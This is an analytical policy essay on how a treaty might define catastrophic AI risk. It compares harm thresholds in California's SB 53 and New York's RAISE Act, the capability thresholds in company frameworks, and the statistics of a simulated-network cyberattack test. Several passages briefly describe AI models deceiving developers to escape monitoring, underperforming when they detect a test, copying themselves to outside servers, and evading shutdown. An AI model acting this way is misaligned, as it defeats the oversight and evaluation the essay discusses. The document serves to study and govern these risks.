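
The last column gives a rough exchange rate between lives and money. Presumably nobody meant to price lives this way, but the ratio affects which harms count. A purely financial loss can reach the threshold quite easily when the ratio is low, while a definition with a high ratio mostly covers casualties.

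None of these numbers has much justification. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, made this criticism of Anthropic's 2023 figures and warned that a company might argue for a higher death-toll threshold to place its system in a lower risk class. Kasirzadeh proposed that international working groups of researchers, ethicists, economists and policymakers set the figures and publish their reasons.

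How much the choice of harm threshold matters depends on the type of risk. A model that can help someone make a contagious pathogen capable of killing 50 people can probably help with one that kills thousands, so thresholds of 50 and 5,000 deaths may well cover much the same models. The choice matters more for cyberattacks, because far more attacks could plausibly cost $1 billion than $100 billion.

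A floor of 50 would also give an international body responsibility for incidents the size of an airliner crash, which national authorities usually handle. A floor in the thousands seems easier to defend for compulsory international powers, with a much lower one for reporting.

### One incident or a running total

Although California halved the number of people who must be harmed, its final definition is probably narrower than the one in the July draft. The draft covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the final law covers only harm from a single incident. The committee's September analysis describes the revised definitions as one of several ways legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

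Suppose a model working without supervision runs a fraud that takes $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, for a total of $2 billion. Under the July wording, this is clearly one scheme, but under the final wording, a court might see 200,000 incidents of $10,000 each. An attacker could also keep incidents separate on purpose, for example by shutting down forty hospitals over several months instead of in one night.

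The obvious fix is to add up the harm from related incidents, such as all the harm that one attacker or one model causes within twelve months. A total for each model is easier to apply, because it is hard to identify an attacker while the attack is still going on. Popular models would then reach the harm threshold sooner than obscure ones. That may be right, since wide use increases the total harm, but their developers would object.

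### How much the model has to contribute

The causal test in SB 53, "materially contribute", is fairly easy to meet. Anthropic's 2023 policy, as Kasirzadeh quotes it, required devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that "wouldn't have occurred without it". If a group could have built a chemical weapon unaided in two years but does it in six months with a model's help, the model has materially contributed to the attack. But the attack would have occurred later without the model, so it would probably fall outside Anthropic's old definition. Kasirzadeh objected that "directly caused" also leaves out longer chains of causes, such as an AI arms race that makes a war more likely.

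SB 53 also narrows its definition by listing what the model must have done. The July draft covered any model able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final law covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If the attackers in the earlier power-grid example, whose blackout killed 60 people, had directed the model at every step, the deaths would exceed the floor but still fall outside the definition. An international body seems to have little reason to make its definition depend on whether a person was supervising.

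One of SB 53's exclusions covers information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). The exclusion is sensible because a model that repeats a textbook adds little danger. The limit to other sources is also important, since otherwise one careless developer's model could make the same information exempt for everyone else. But "substantially similar" is hard to apply. A model might combine fifty public papers, each harmless by itself, into a usable method, and the developer could claim that all of it was already public.

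Another exclusion covers lawful activity by the federal government. A state legislature has obvious reasons not to regulate the federal government, and New York copied the wording. In a treaty, an equivalent exclusion would exempt whatever each government's own law allows, including most military and intelligence uses. Governments may insist on something like it, but it should be a separate article that they negotiate openly, because including it in the definition would put those uses entirely outside the treaty body's oversight.

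### Working back from an outcome

Meta has tried to connect harm to testing more systematically. It uses the outcome-based approach that the Frontier Model Forum describes, which starts with intolerable outcomes, then moves to threat scenarios and then to tests. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), applies this approach to chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta justifies the method by arguing that catastrophic outcomes change less over time than the capabilities of any particular model.

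One of the outcomes Meta lists is a cyberattack through previously unknown flaws in popular software that causes "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". In the matching scenario, a model finds and exploits flaws that would take a team of experts at least a month to find, and does it much more cheaply. Meta tests for this directly and rates a model "high" risk if, for example, an agent built on it demonstrates a working attack on a critical flaw in widely used code. Such a model needs safeguards before release.

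An outcome belongs in Meta's framework only if it meets four criteria:

- someone can trace and simulate a path to it
- the harm would be large and devastating
- nobody could bring it about in the same way without general-purpose AI
- its effects would be immediate, or impossible to remedy

Meta gives no number of deaths or dollars for any of these outcomes. It defines its tests fairly exactly but leaves the catastrophe undefined, which is roughly the reverse of SB 53. An outsider with access to the model could repeat the tests but could not check whether Meta had chosen the right outcomes.

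The required causal link between a model and a scenario has also changed. The Frontier Model Forum, describing Meta's first version, wrote of models that could "uniquely enable" a scenario. In the second version, a model is rated "high" if it could "substantially contribute" to one. This is an improvement, because under the earlier wording a developer could almost always argue that some other tool would have enabled the scenario too. Drafters would do well to borrow the sequence from outcome to scenario to test, with a minimum level of harm set at the start.

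### What developers must report

Both state laws also define a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the state. California legislators narrowed this definition considerably between July and September 2025.

| Event | July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the model's weights | Report | Report only if death or bodily injury results |
| The developer loses control of the model | Report if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Report only if it causes death or bodily injury |
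| The model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test for this | Report | Report only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A catastrophic risk results in actual harm | Report | Report |

New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same four categories of reportable incident as California. The earlier version, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, defined a reportable incident as one that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. So in both states, a developer that discovers the theft of its most dangerous model now need not report it as a critical safety incident until someone gets hurt. This seems a serious mistake, because other governments need to be warned before the thief uses the model.

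California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York gives 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. New York's wording is better, since a company can delay "discovering" an incident by not looking into it. Both states require a warning within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the 24-hour requirement applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, and three of the four categories require actual harm.

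These rules require loss of control to be reported even if it injures only one person. That requirement is worth copying because it lets officials learn about events far below the floor of 50.

### Proving what AI did

A realised-harm definition requires establishing how much of the harm AI caused, which is much harder than counting deaths or adding up insurance claims. Suppose that a region had ten poisonings a year before capable models existed and has fifteen a year now, and that nothing else has changed. AI is responsible for five of the fifteen, but the chance that any particular poisoning would not have happened without AI is only one in three. A court that required a probability above one half would reject all fifteen claims.

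"Materially contribute" avoids that result because investigators only have to show that the attackers received substantial help. Saved conversations with the model would be good evidence, but the developer usually holds them, and it has no record if the attackers ran a model with published weights on their own computers. An outcome clause therefore needs a duty to keep records, and even then it will work better for models that stay on a company's servers.

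A developer can dispute what caused the harm, and the amended RAISE Act expressly preserves its right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible. That right is fair in a dispute about damages, but requiring the cause to be settled before emergency action would be disastrous, because the argument could go on for years.

Developers also risk little money by delaying a report. New York's maximum penalty for failing to report is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California legislators cut their maximum from $10 million to $1 million. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Both states let members of the public report incidents, so officials can still learn about some that developers don't report. An international body could also accept reports from hospitals, insurers and network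 operators, since they often see the damage first.

### Harm that accumulates

Some critics think a definition built around single disasters overlooks the more likely kind of catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse. The "decisive" kind is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. The "accumulative" kind is a long series of smaller disruptions, such as AI-generated propaganda, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the loss of jobs to automation. Each disruption is survivable, but together they weaken institutions, markets and trust until a shock that a healthy society would have absorbed causes a collapse.

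Adding up harm across incidents would solve part of this problem. If 200 incidents kill ten people each, a clause that uses a running total would count 2,000 deaths, while a single-incident clause would count none. But Kasirzadeh's argument is mostly about how harms interact. A disinformation campaign may kill nobody and still leave a country less able to respond to a later epidemic, and a count of deaths or dollars would not show this until the epidemic came.

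Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that thresholds should also cover compounding harm from smaller risks. Their first draft limited intolerable risks to dangerous capabilities in the hands of malicious users. After consulting outside experts, they added large-scale discrimination, economic disruption and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms".

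Many governments would resist because of that last phrase. An international body with authority over unwelcome changes in values would have authority over most of politics, and governments disagree sharply about which changes are unwelcome. A narrow floor limits the body's mandate, which makes governments more likely to sign and gives its staff a manageable job. Meta similarly leaves harms that unfold gradually to its other safety processes.

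Kasirzadeh may well be right about the danger of gradual harm, but that alone does not justify extending compulsory powers to it. Gradual harm leaves time for ordinary politics to respond, at least in its early stages, and no inspector could identify the day it became catastrophic. It would probably be better to let the body study accumulating harm and publish its findings, but reserve its compulsory powers for harm above a minimum level, counting related incidents together. This would still leave a slow collapse unaddressed if governments ignored the studies.

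### When the harm comes too late

A trigger based on realised harm is useful only if someone can still act after the harm occurs. After a chemical attack, a government can arrest the attackers and restrict the model they used. But loss of control, as Meta defines it, leaves people with no feasible way to get control back. Suppose that a model copies itself to computers around the world in March and causes its first deaths in September. The trigger would take effect in September, six months after the last good opportunity to stop the model. Raising the threshold for deaths makes this worse, because more people have to die before the trigger takes effect.

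SB 53's reporting rules have this weakness. If a model escaped to outside servers without hurting anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the model had used deception against the developer's controls in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer might not have to report an escape through an ordinary software flaw.

Meta gave up on defining loss of control by harm because, it argues, many of the possible harms and their timing are not reasonably foreseeable. Its framework instead lists failures of control as the outcomes to prevent, such as losing the ability to evaluate a model before release or to monitor it in operation. Meta assumes that these failures would eventually lead to catastrophic harm. Since a company committed to working from outcomes found harm unusable for loss of control, a treaty should probably not rely on it either. Staff can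 observe a failure of control while there may still be time to respond.

Harm that has already occurred remains the natural basis for liability, but liability does not need a catastrophic threshold, since one injured person's claim should not depend on whether fifty others were hurt. Neither state has used its definition to set liability for harm. New York's act penalises developers for failures such as not publishing, not reporting or breaking their own safety frameworks, and it gives victims no right to sue under it.

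Records of harm also help officials learn which dangers are real. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries each year, starting in January 2027, of the incidents it has reviewed. New York's new AI office must do the same from January 2028. These summaries will be of limited use to other developers, who need to know what went wrong and which safeguards were involved. An international body could share fuller accounts confidentially, much as aviation authorities do with near misses.

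The same records can test forecasts. Suppose assessors give each of 100 models a 5% chance of contributing to at least $10 million of damage within a year. They should expect about five such cases. If fifteen occur, their estimates were probably too low, and officials have reason to distrust the same assessors' estimates for larger disasters. Officials would learn this without waiting for a catastrophe, provided developers had to report damage of $10 million or more.

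## Defining the risk by what a model can do

A capability-based definition can apply before anyone has misused the model, which is its main advantage over one based on harm. To be usable, it has to describe a dangerous ability precisely enough that two competent testers would reach the same conclusion about the same model. The thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are not yet that precise.

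### The parts of a threshold

In the power-grid example, the capability clause required a model to take over a replica network's circuit breakers in at least one attempt out of ten. Two testers could still disagree about whether a model meets it. One might let the model work for an hour and the other for a week, or one might supply standard security software and the other nothing. A usable threshold has to settle seven things:

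- the task
- the level of success that counts, such as finishing the whole task in a tenth of attempts
- who the model is helping, if anyone, and what skills and money they have
- the baseline, meaning what those people could do without the model
- the tools that testers give the model
- the computing budget for each attempt
- the number of attempts

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, including the tools, the budget and the number of attempts they give it. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic (2026) records on the update page for its safety policy that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It considered the risk of a serious underestimate low.

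Naming a well-known test leaves these questions open. CyberGym is a set of 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws. Anterola and colleagues report a top success rate of about 20% on the full set, but 81.8% for GPT-5.5 on a subset that OpenAI ran with its own test software. Some of the gap may come from a better model and some from easier tasks. If a clause named CyberGym and a pass mark of 50%, the developer could choose the version of the test that suited it.

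The baseline matters when a threshold concerns uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of causing harm. Suppose that a group has a 2% chance of making a certain weapon with the tools of 2021, and that each of five successive models adds 3 percentage points. The fifth model brings the chance to 17%, an uplift of 15 points over the 2021 tools but only 3 over the previous model. If the threshold is 10 points, the fourth and fifth models exceed it when uplift is measured against 2021, but none of the five does when each is measured against the one before it. A treaty should therefore fix the date of its baseline.

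### What the companies' wording leaves open

OpenAI's current thresholds date from April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was coming, but OpenAI was still applying the existing cyber threshold in September. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April, and Anthropic's policy from July. The table compares five thresholds from these companies with the list above.

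| | OpenAI, cyber (Critical) | OpenAI, biology (High) | Google DeepMind, cyber | Anthropic, novel weapons | Anthropic, AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find and exploit unknown flaws, or carry out whole attacks | Create known threats | "High impact" attacks | Design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon | All the work of its research staff |
| Level of success | "Many" well-protected systems | "Meaningful" help | Enough for "severe" expected harm | The whole process | Full replacement, or a doubled pace of progress |
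| Who is helped | Nobody; the model works alone | Novices | Not stated | A well-resourced team | The company |
| Baseline | Not needed | Tools of 2021 | No generative AI | Best AI models of 2023 | Past progress without much help from AI |
| Tools and budget | Tools, but not which | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Cost within a factor of five |

None of the five gives a number of attempts. The companies choose tools and budgets when they test, but the thresholds don't commit them to particular ones. Google DeepMind, for example, aims to use "appropriate" software and computing power in its tests. It is somewhat cautious because outsiders may put more effort into bringing out a capability than its own testers do.

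According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new routes. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

The Critical threshold for cyberattacks avoids the difficulty of measuring uplift, because it concerns what a model does with no person guiding it. But its phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems" leaves a lot to judgement. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in a model called Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. In expert-led assessments, Astra had found previously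 unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and had turned them into working attacks. The finding seems right, but another company could have read the same words and decided that two kinds of system were not "many".

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and describes them as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm. Several of them are partly based on outcomes. Like the cyber level, the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons depends on added expected harm, in this case from helping "low to medium resourced actors". A tester can measure the help by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. But expected harm also depends on how many people want to carry out such an attack, how often they would succeed and how many people they would kill, which no test of the model can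 measure. Strictly speaking, an unchanged model could drop below the level because a government improved its defences. The exploratory level for manipulation also combines capability with outcome. Experiments can show whether a model systematically changes people's beliefs, but not whether severe harm would follow.

The thresholds for automated AI research are even harder to apply. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if Anthropic judges that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles its pace and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace means achieving two years' gain, which is 81-fold, in one year.

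In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the comparison is with past progress, not with what progress would have been without AI. Suppose research would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI, but AI tools kept it at the usual pace. The tools would have doubled the pace, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic argues that a steady trend gives little reason to expect a runaway acceleration. It also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

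One of Google DeepMind's levels for AI research applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has substantially sped up as a result. Like Anthropic's second route, this describes something that has already happened. A body that relied on this wording would learn of the capability only after it had taken effect. A realised-harm definition has the same problem, although faster research isn't itself a harm.

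Anthropic's first route can apply earlier, but it depends heavily on opinion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined how Anthropic decided in February 2026 that its Opus 4.6 model could not easily automate the jobs of entry-level researchers. Models had already reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that ruling out that a model had reached the research threshold then in force required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

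### An attack on a simulated network

A model's ability to carry out cyberattacks is easier to measure, because a computer can run the test and check the result. Anterola and colleagues propose one minimum threshold for all companies, based on an exercise in which a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, always starting from the same point of entry. The table shows the results they collected, with a 95% confidence interval for each success rate in the last column.

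| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Full completions | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

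Mythos Preview finished 3 out of 10 attempts in an earlier evaluation. Its average of 22 steps probably comes from that evaluation. If it had finished 6 times, those runs would account for 192 of the 220 steps completed across all ten attempts, and the four failures would have averaged only 7 steps.

The results depend heavily on the computing budget, which testers usually set in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Folkerts and colleagues, whose experiments supply most of these figures, found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at 100 million. The relationship was logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in the budget adds about the same amount. If a model averaged 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 15.9 with 100 million, it should average nearly 22 with a billion. GPT-4o's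 average comes from a budget of 10 million tokens, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

A threshold without a budget therefore has no fixed meaning. A developer could truthfully report that its model had failed every attempt, while an attacker with ten times the budget could succeed. Anterola and colleagues fix the budget at 100 million tokens and require everyone to use the same test software. That makes results comparable, though attackers won't keep to the limit. A treaty body could run a few attempts with a much larger budget to see how quickly the results improve.

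The lowest of the proposal's several levels applies when a model's rate of full completion is "distinguishable from zero". Higher levels would cover finding flaws without human help, and then complete attacks on well-protected targets. The proposal sets the lowest level at zero because no model released before 2026 had ever finished the exercise, and because any other figure, such as 5%, would invite arguments for 4% or 6%. The proposal also converts scores into expected losses in dollars, but the lowest level does not depend on that conversion.

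The lowest rung went out of date quickly. In February 2026 no model had completed the exercise, and by April the latest models from two companies had. OpenAI's later Astra can attack well-protected real systems, so it would almost certainly reach this rung too. Anterola and colleagues accept that the policy question has moved to the higher rungs. Governments can take years to ratify a treaty, so one that specified the rung itself might be obsolete before it entered into force. It would be better for the treaty to state the kind of capability and let a technical committee update the test.

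### What ten attempts can show

A model that fails ten times in a row may still succeed fairly often. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which is about 2.5% when *p* is 31%. A 95% interval conventionally uses a 2.5% cut-off at each end, so 0 successes in 10 is compatible with any true rate up to about 31%.

Anterola and colleagues list the success rates of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex as below 5%, but their counts can't support that. A tester would need 72 failures in a row to rule out a 5% rate by the same standard, since 0.95⁷² is about 2.5%.

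For 2 successes in 10, the confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, but if the two were equally capable, a gap at least that large would appear about 17% of the time. There is stronger evidence for a general jump in 2026. The three models before GPT-5.5 in the table failed all 35 of their attempts, while GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both released in April, succeeded in 8 of 20.

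The proposal tries to stop the outcome from depending on one lucky run by using the lower end of the interval. The rung applies only if that lower end is above zero. Unfortunately this changes nothing. A model with a true rate of zero can never succeed, so a single success is enough to exclude zero. With 1 success in 10 the lower end is about 0.25%, and with 1 in 1,000 it is about 0.0025%, which is still above zero. The rule amounts to "at least one success", and how often it applies depends on how many times the testers try:

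| True success rate | Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |

Under this rule, a test of ten attempts would miss a model with a 5% success rate about 60% of the time. That success rate may well be dangerous, because an attacker can try against many targets, and twenty independent attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success. Anterola and colleagues require testers to fix the number of attempts in advance, which stops a developer from ending the test early, but ten attempts are too few to detect such a model reliably.

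A trigger that needs only one success should rarely raise false alarms, because a success in a sound exercise proves that the model can do the task. False alarms would come mainly from faults in the exercise, such as an unintended shortcut, and testers can look for those by reading the record of the successful run. The weakness is that if the model fails ten times, people will naturally treat that as evidence of safety.

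One remedy is to reverse the burden of proof. The treaty could require the upper end of the interval to be below a stated rate, say 5%, before the body treats a model as lacking the capability. Ten attempts without a success would not be enough, but 72 would. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that is about 7 billion tokens, which a company that trains frontier models can probably afford. OpenAI in effect took a similar approach when it tightened security for Astra because it "cannot rule out" the capability. Google DeepMind uses the same standard for one early-warning level, which applies when it cannot rule out that a model could significantly undermine human control.

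A body could use both rules, so that one success would lead to a closer examination and only a long run of failures would end the testing. Models that produced neither result would need more testing. Setting a rate matters more than its exact value, because without one nobody can calculate how many attempts are enough.

### Biological weapons

Seventy-two attempts are practical when a computer runs the exercise. But a test of whether a model helps people do laboratory work needs volunteers, supervision and a harmless substitute for the dangerous task, and each attempt can take weeks. The companies' wording has also caused the most trouble in biology.

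Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy known types of weapon. Until May 2026, the upper one covered models that could "significantly help" more capable groups, such as expert-backed teams, make and deploy weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

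In April 2026 Anthropic published the system card, or technical report, for Claude Opus 4.7. According to Anterola and colleagues, who quote the card, Anthropic conceded that the upper threshold, taken "at face value", already covered Opus 4.7 and "many models". It called this "a very literal reading of the current language" that did not match the risks its policy addressed, and concluded that Opus 4.7 did not cross the threshold. Anthropic also found it hard to be confident about whether a model crosses the lower threshold.

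Anthropic had a good reason not to read its threshold literally, since a good textbook or a search engine also significantly helps a chemist. But a threshold that its own developer won't read literally can't bind anyone. If a government had to enforce it, the developer could always argue that the words meant something narrower.

The May revision replaced "significantly help" with "functionally substitute". The threshold now covers a model that lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the policy's notes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, there might be hundreds of such specialists worldwide, and the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The new wording and notes specify far more of the seven parts than the old wording did.

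The new wording also covers less. In its later risk report, Anthropic accepts that its models may give significant uplift to relevant groups but finds that they don't meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objects that the new wording covers only models that substitute for scarce expertise and leaves out other ways a model could help. For example, a model that let an existing team of specialists work twice as fast would not substitute for any of them. Anthropic rewrote the limit a month after conceding that its model exceeded the literal version. The revision may have been an honest attempt to say what the company had meant, but an international body should not give developers the power to rewrite a limit.

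*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review published on the forum LessWrong, mostly agreed with the result for this later model, concluding that it probably did not meet the upper threshold. The reviewers warned that the same level of testing would be too shallow for more powerful models, and called for more tests with human participants.

Existing tests mostly measure knowledge. Anterola and colleagues divide the path to a biological attack into stages and find that some barriers are informational, while others are physical or depend on practical skill acquired in a laboratory. Some later stages have no agreed test. A high score therefore shows that a model knows a lot, but not that a novice using it would succeed. Anterola and colleagues proposed a number for cyberattacks but decided that the evidence was too thin to propose one for biology.

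Companies have dealt with this uncertainty by taking precautions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards as a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having High capability in biology without definitive evidence. This seems a reasonable rule for safeguards that cost fairly little. It would be harder to justify stopping a release this way, because the case against a model would be stronger the less anyone knew about it, though the rule would also give developers a good reason to pay for better tests.

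### Why Anthropic gave up preset tests

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, specified tests in advance, and details such as how much computing power to spend on elicitation. In October 2024, in the first of two steps away from this approach, the company replaced the preset tests with a general requirement to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. Its reasons were that preset tests may miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early, and that the best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one.

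Version 3, released in February 2026, commits Anthropic to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the threats considered, the evidence about its models' capabilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify going ahead. The thresholds remain, but the stronger measures attached to them are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic no longer promises to follow on its own.

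In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund assess the change for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They describe two reasons for it. The first is that a company that paused alone might fall behind less careful rivals. The second is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would require very costly safeguards or even a pause. The second reason applies to any capability-based trigger, including one in a treaty, because a developer gains more from a favourable test result when the consequences of crossing the threshold are more severe.

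Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the new policy, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but later came to view it more positively. They value its greater openness, especially about models used only internally, and think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments nobody will follow. But the system depends largely on self-reporting. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published version. It must seek outside review only in narrow circumstances, though since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to request a review.

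A risk report gives an international body little to act on. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models act against human intentions in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An outsider can see that the company is more worried than before, but it is much harder to tell what evidence would have moved the estimate to "moderate", or whether another company would have used the same word.

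Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and suggests that third parties should decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. An international body would probably do better to use both preset tests and safety cases. The tests can determine when a developer must make its case, and the case can include dangers that the tests miss. The tests will need frequent revision, and a company's difficulty in getting its board to approve them is a reason to give the job to specialists rather than abandon tests.

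### Red lines and national laws

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which goes beyond safeguards and urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit some things outright. One of the organisers' examples is giving an AI system authority over the launch of nuclear weapons, a use that governments can ban whatever the system is able to do. Another is building systems that can copy themselves without permission. A ban on that defines the risk by capability, so it needs all the parts of a threshold.

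Outright bans suit uses better than capabilities. A model's ability to find unknown software flaws can be dangerous, but defenders also need it to fix those flaws. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes how the company strengthened its protections and released Astra on 3 September. A treaty with a red line against this ability would have prohibited that release, whether or not it was wise, and deprived defenders of the model. A ban seems more workable for a capability with little legitimate use, such as evading shutdown.

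In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied laws in places with no frontier developer of their own, including the European Union. They found that prohibitions cover what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm".

That conclusion is a little too strong. Officials can enforce a ban on a use as soon as the use begins, so they may be able to stop a city's illegal mass surveillance before it does much damage. But a biological attack or the sabotage of a power grid does harm almost as soon as it begins, so banning those uses is no substitute for detecting the capability beforehand.

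Most of these governments would also struggle to enforce a limit on capabilities. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction outside the EU that legally requires developers to evaluate their models, and almost every public body that evaluates models lacks the power to act on the results. Only 22% of the provisions they examined are in binding law. An international body could test models for countries that have no developer, but those countries would still need laws that let them act on the results.

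Anthropic governs itself by capability, but in a June 2026 policy proposal it suggested that legislation use training compute, together with revenue or research spending, to decide which developers to regulate (Anthropic, 2026). It also suggested using California's definition of catastrophic risk. It added that a capability threshold may make sense over time, as the computing power needed to train a dangerous model falls.

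### Capability and access

Critics of capability-based definitions argue that they measure the wrong thing. As the power-grid example showed, the danger from a capability also depends on who can use the model and how well potential victims can defend themselves. An oversight body that ignored these factors would spend much of its time on models that would never harm anyone.

The companies' own policies partly support this. Google DeepMind argues against very high security for models with dangerous cyber capabilities partly because automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage if someone stole one. Anthropic's list covers "capability or usage" thresholds, and its threshold for misaligned systems depends on what a model could do, what it can access and how heavily people rely on it.

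Capability can still be a good trigger, even though the objection is correct about risk. Access can change quickly, since a company can open a model to the public in an afternoon and a thief can copy it almost as fast, but the capability has been there since training. Testers can find it while only the developer has the model, when access is easy to restrict and there are no copies to track down. They can also measure it without guessing how many people want to attack a power grid or how quickly utilities will repair their systems. The body can then consider access and defences when deciding how to respond, so a model that stays on a secure computer might need only an inspection of that computer.

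Capability tests are less convincing when they find nothing. Some models may underperform if they detect a test, and even if they don't, a failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the tools and budget available at the time. A year later, outsiders with better tools and cheaper computing power may get the same model to do more. Testers who report that a model lacks a dangerous capability should therefore state how hard they tried to elicit it and give the finding an expiry date. That date should be earliest for models with published weights, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

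## Checking capability claims and preventing manipulation

A capability-based definition depends on test results, which at present usually come from the company that built the model. An international body would have to check these results, sometimes against the wishes of the developer's own government. *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a CalMatters story published by Lost Coast Outpost, reports that nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. Outside checking has broad support in principle, but it is harder to agree on what the evaluators get to see.

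### What an inspector would need

Suppose the developer in the power-grid example reports that its model failed every attempt to take over the replica network. An inspector from another country needs access to the model to confirm this, because a report can leave things out. The inspector also needs a version without safeguards, because a thief or a clever user might get around them. If the model available through the public service refuses to attack the network, the inspector learns that its safeguards worked, but not whether it could have carried out the attack.

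That version may be the most dangerous thing the developer owns. Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal would require anyone with access to such versions to have security that matches the consequences of a theft. Testing on the developer's premises can reduce the danger because the model never leaves, but the developer then controls the computers that run the test.

The inspector should bring the test, and the treaty should guarantee enough computing power to run it. As the previous section showed, ruling out a 5% success rate takes 72 failures in a row. Without that guarantee, a developer could grant full access to the model but allow too little computing time for the results to mean anything.

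The Center for Democracy & Technology's *CA AI Working Group Draft Report Comments* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues arguing that evaluators need information about a model's training and deployment as well as the ability to query it. For example, a high score is weaker evidence of capability if the model was trained on the same tasks. Anthropic would give evaluators its unredacted risk report, its most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions.

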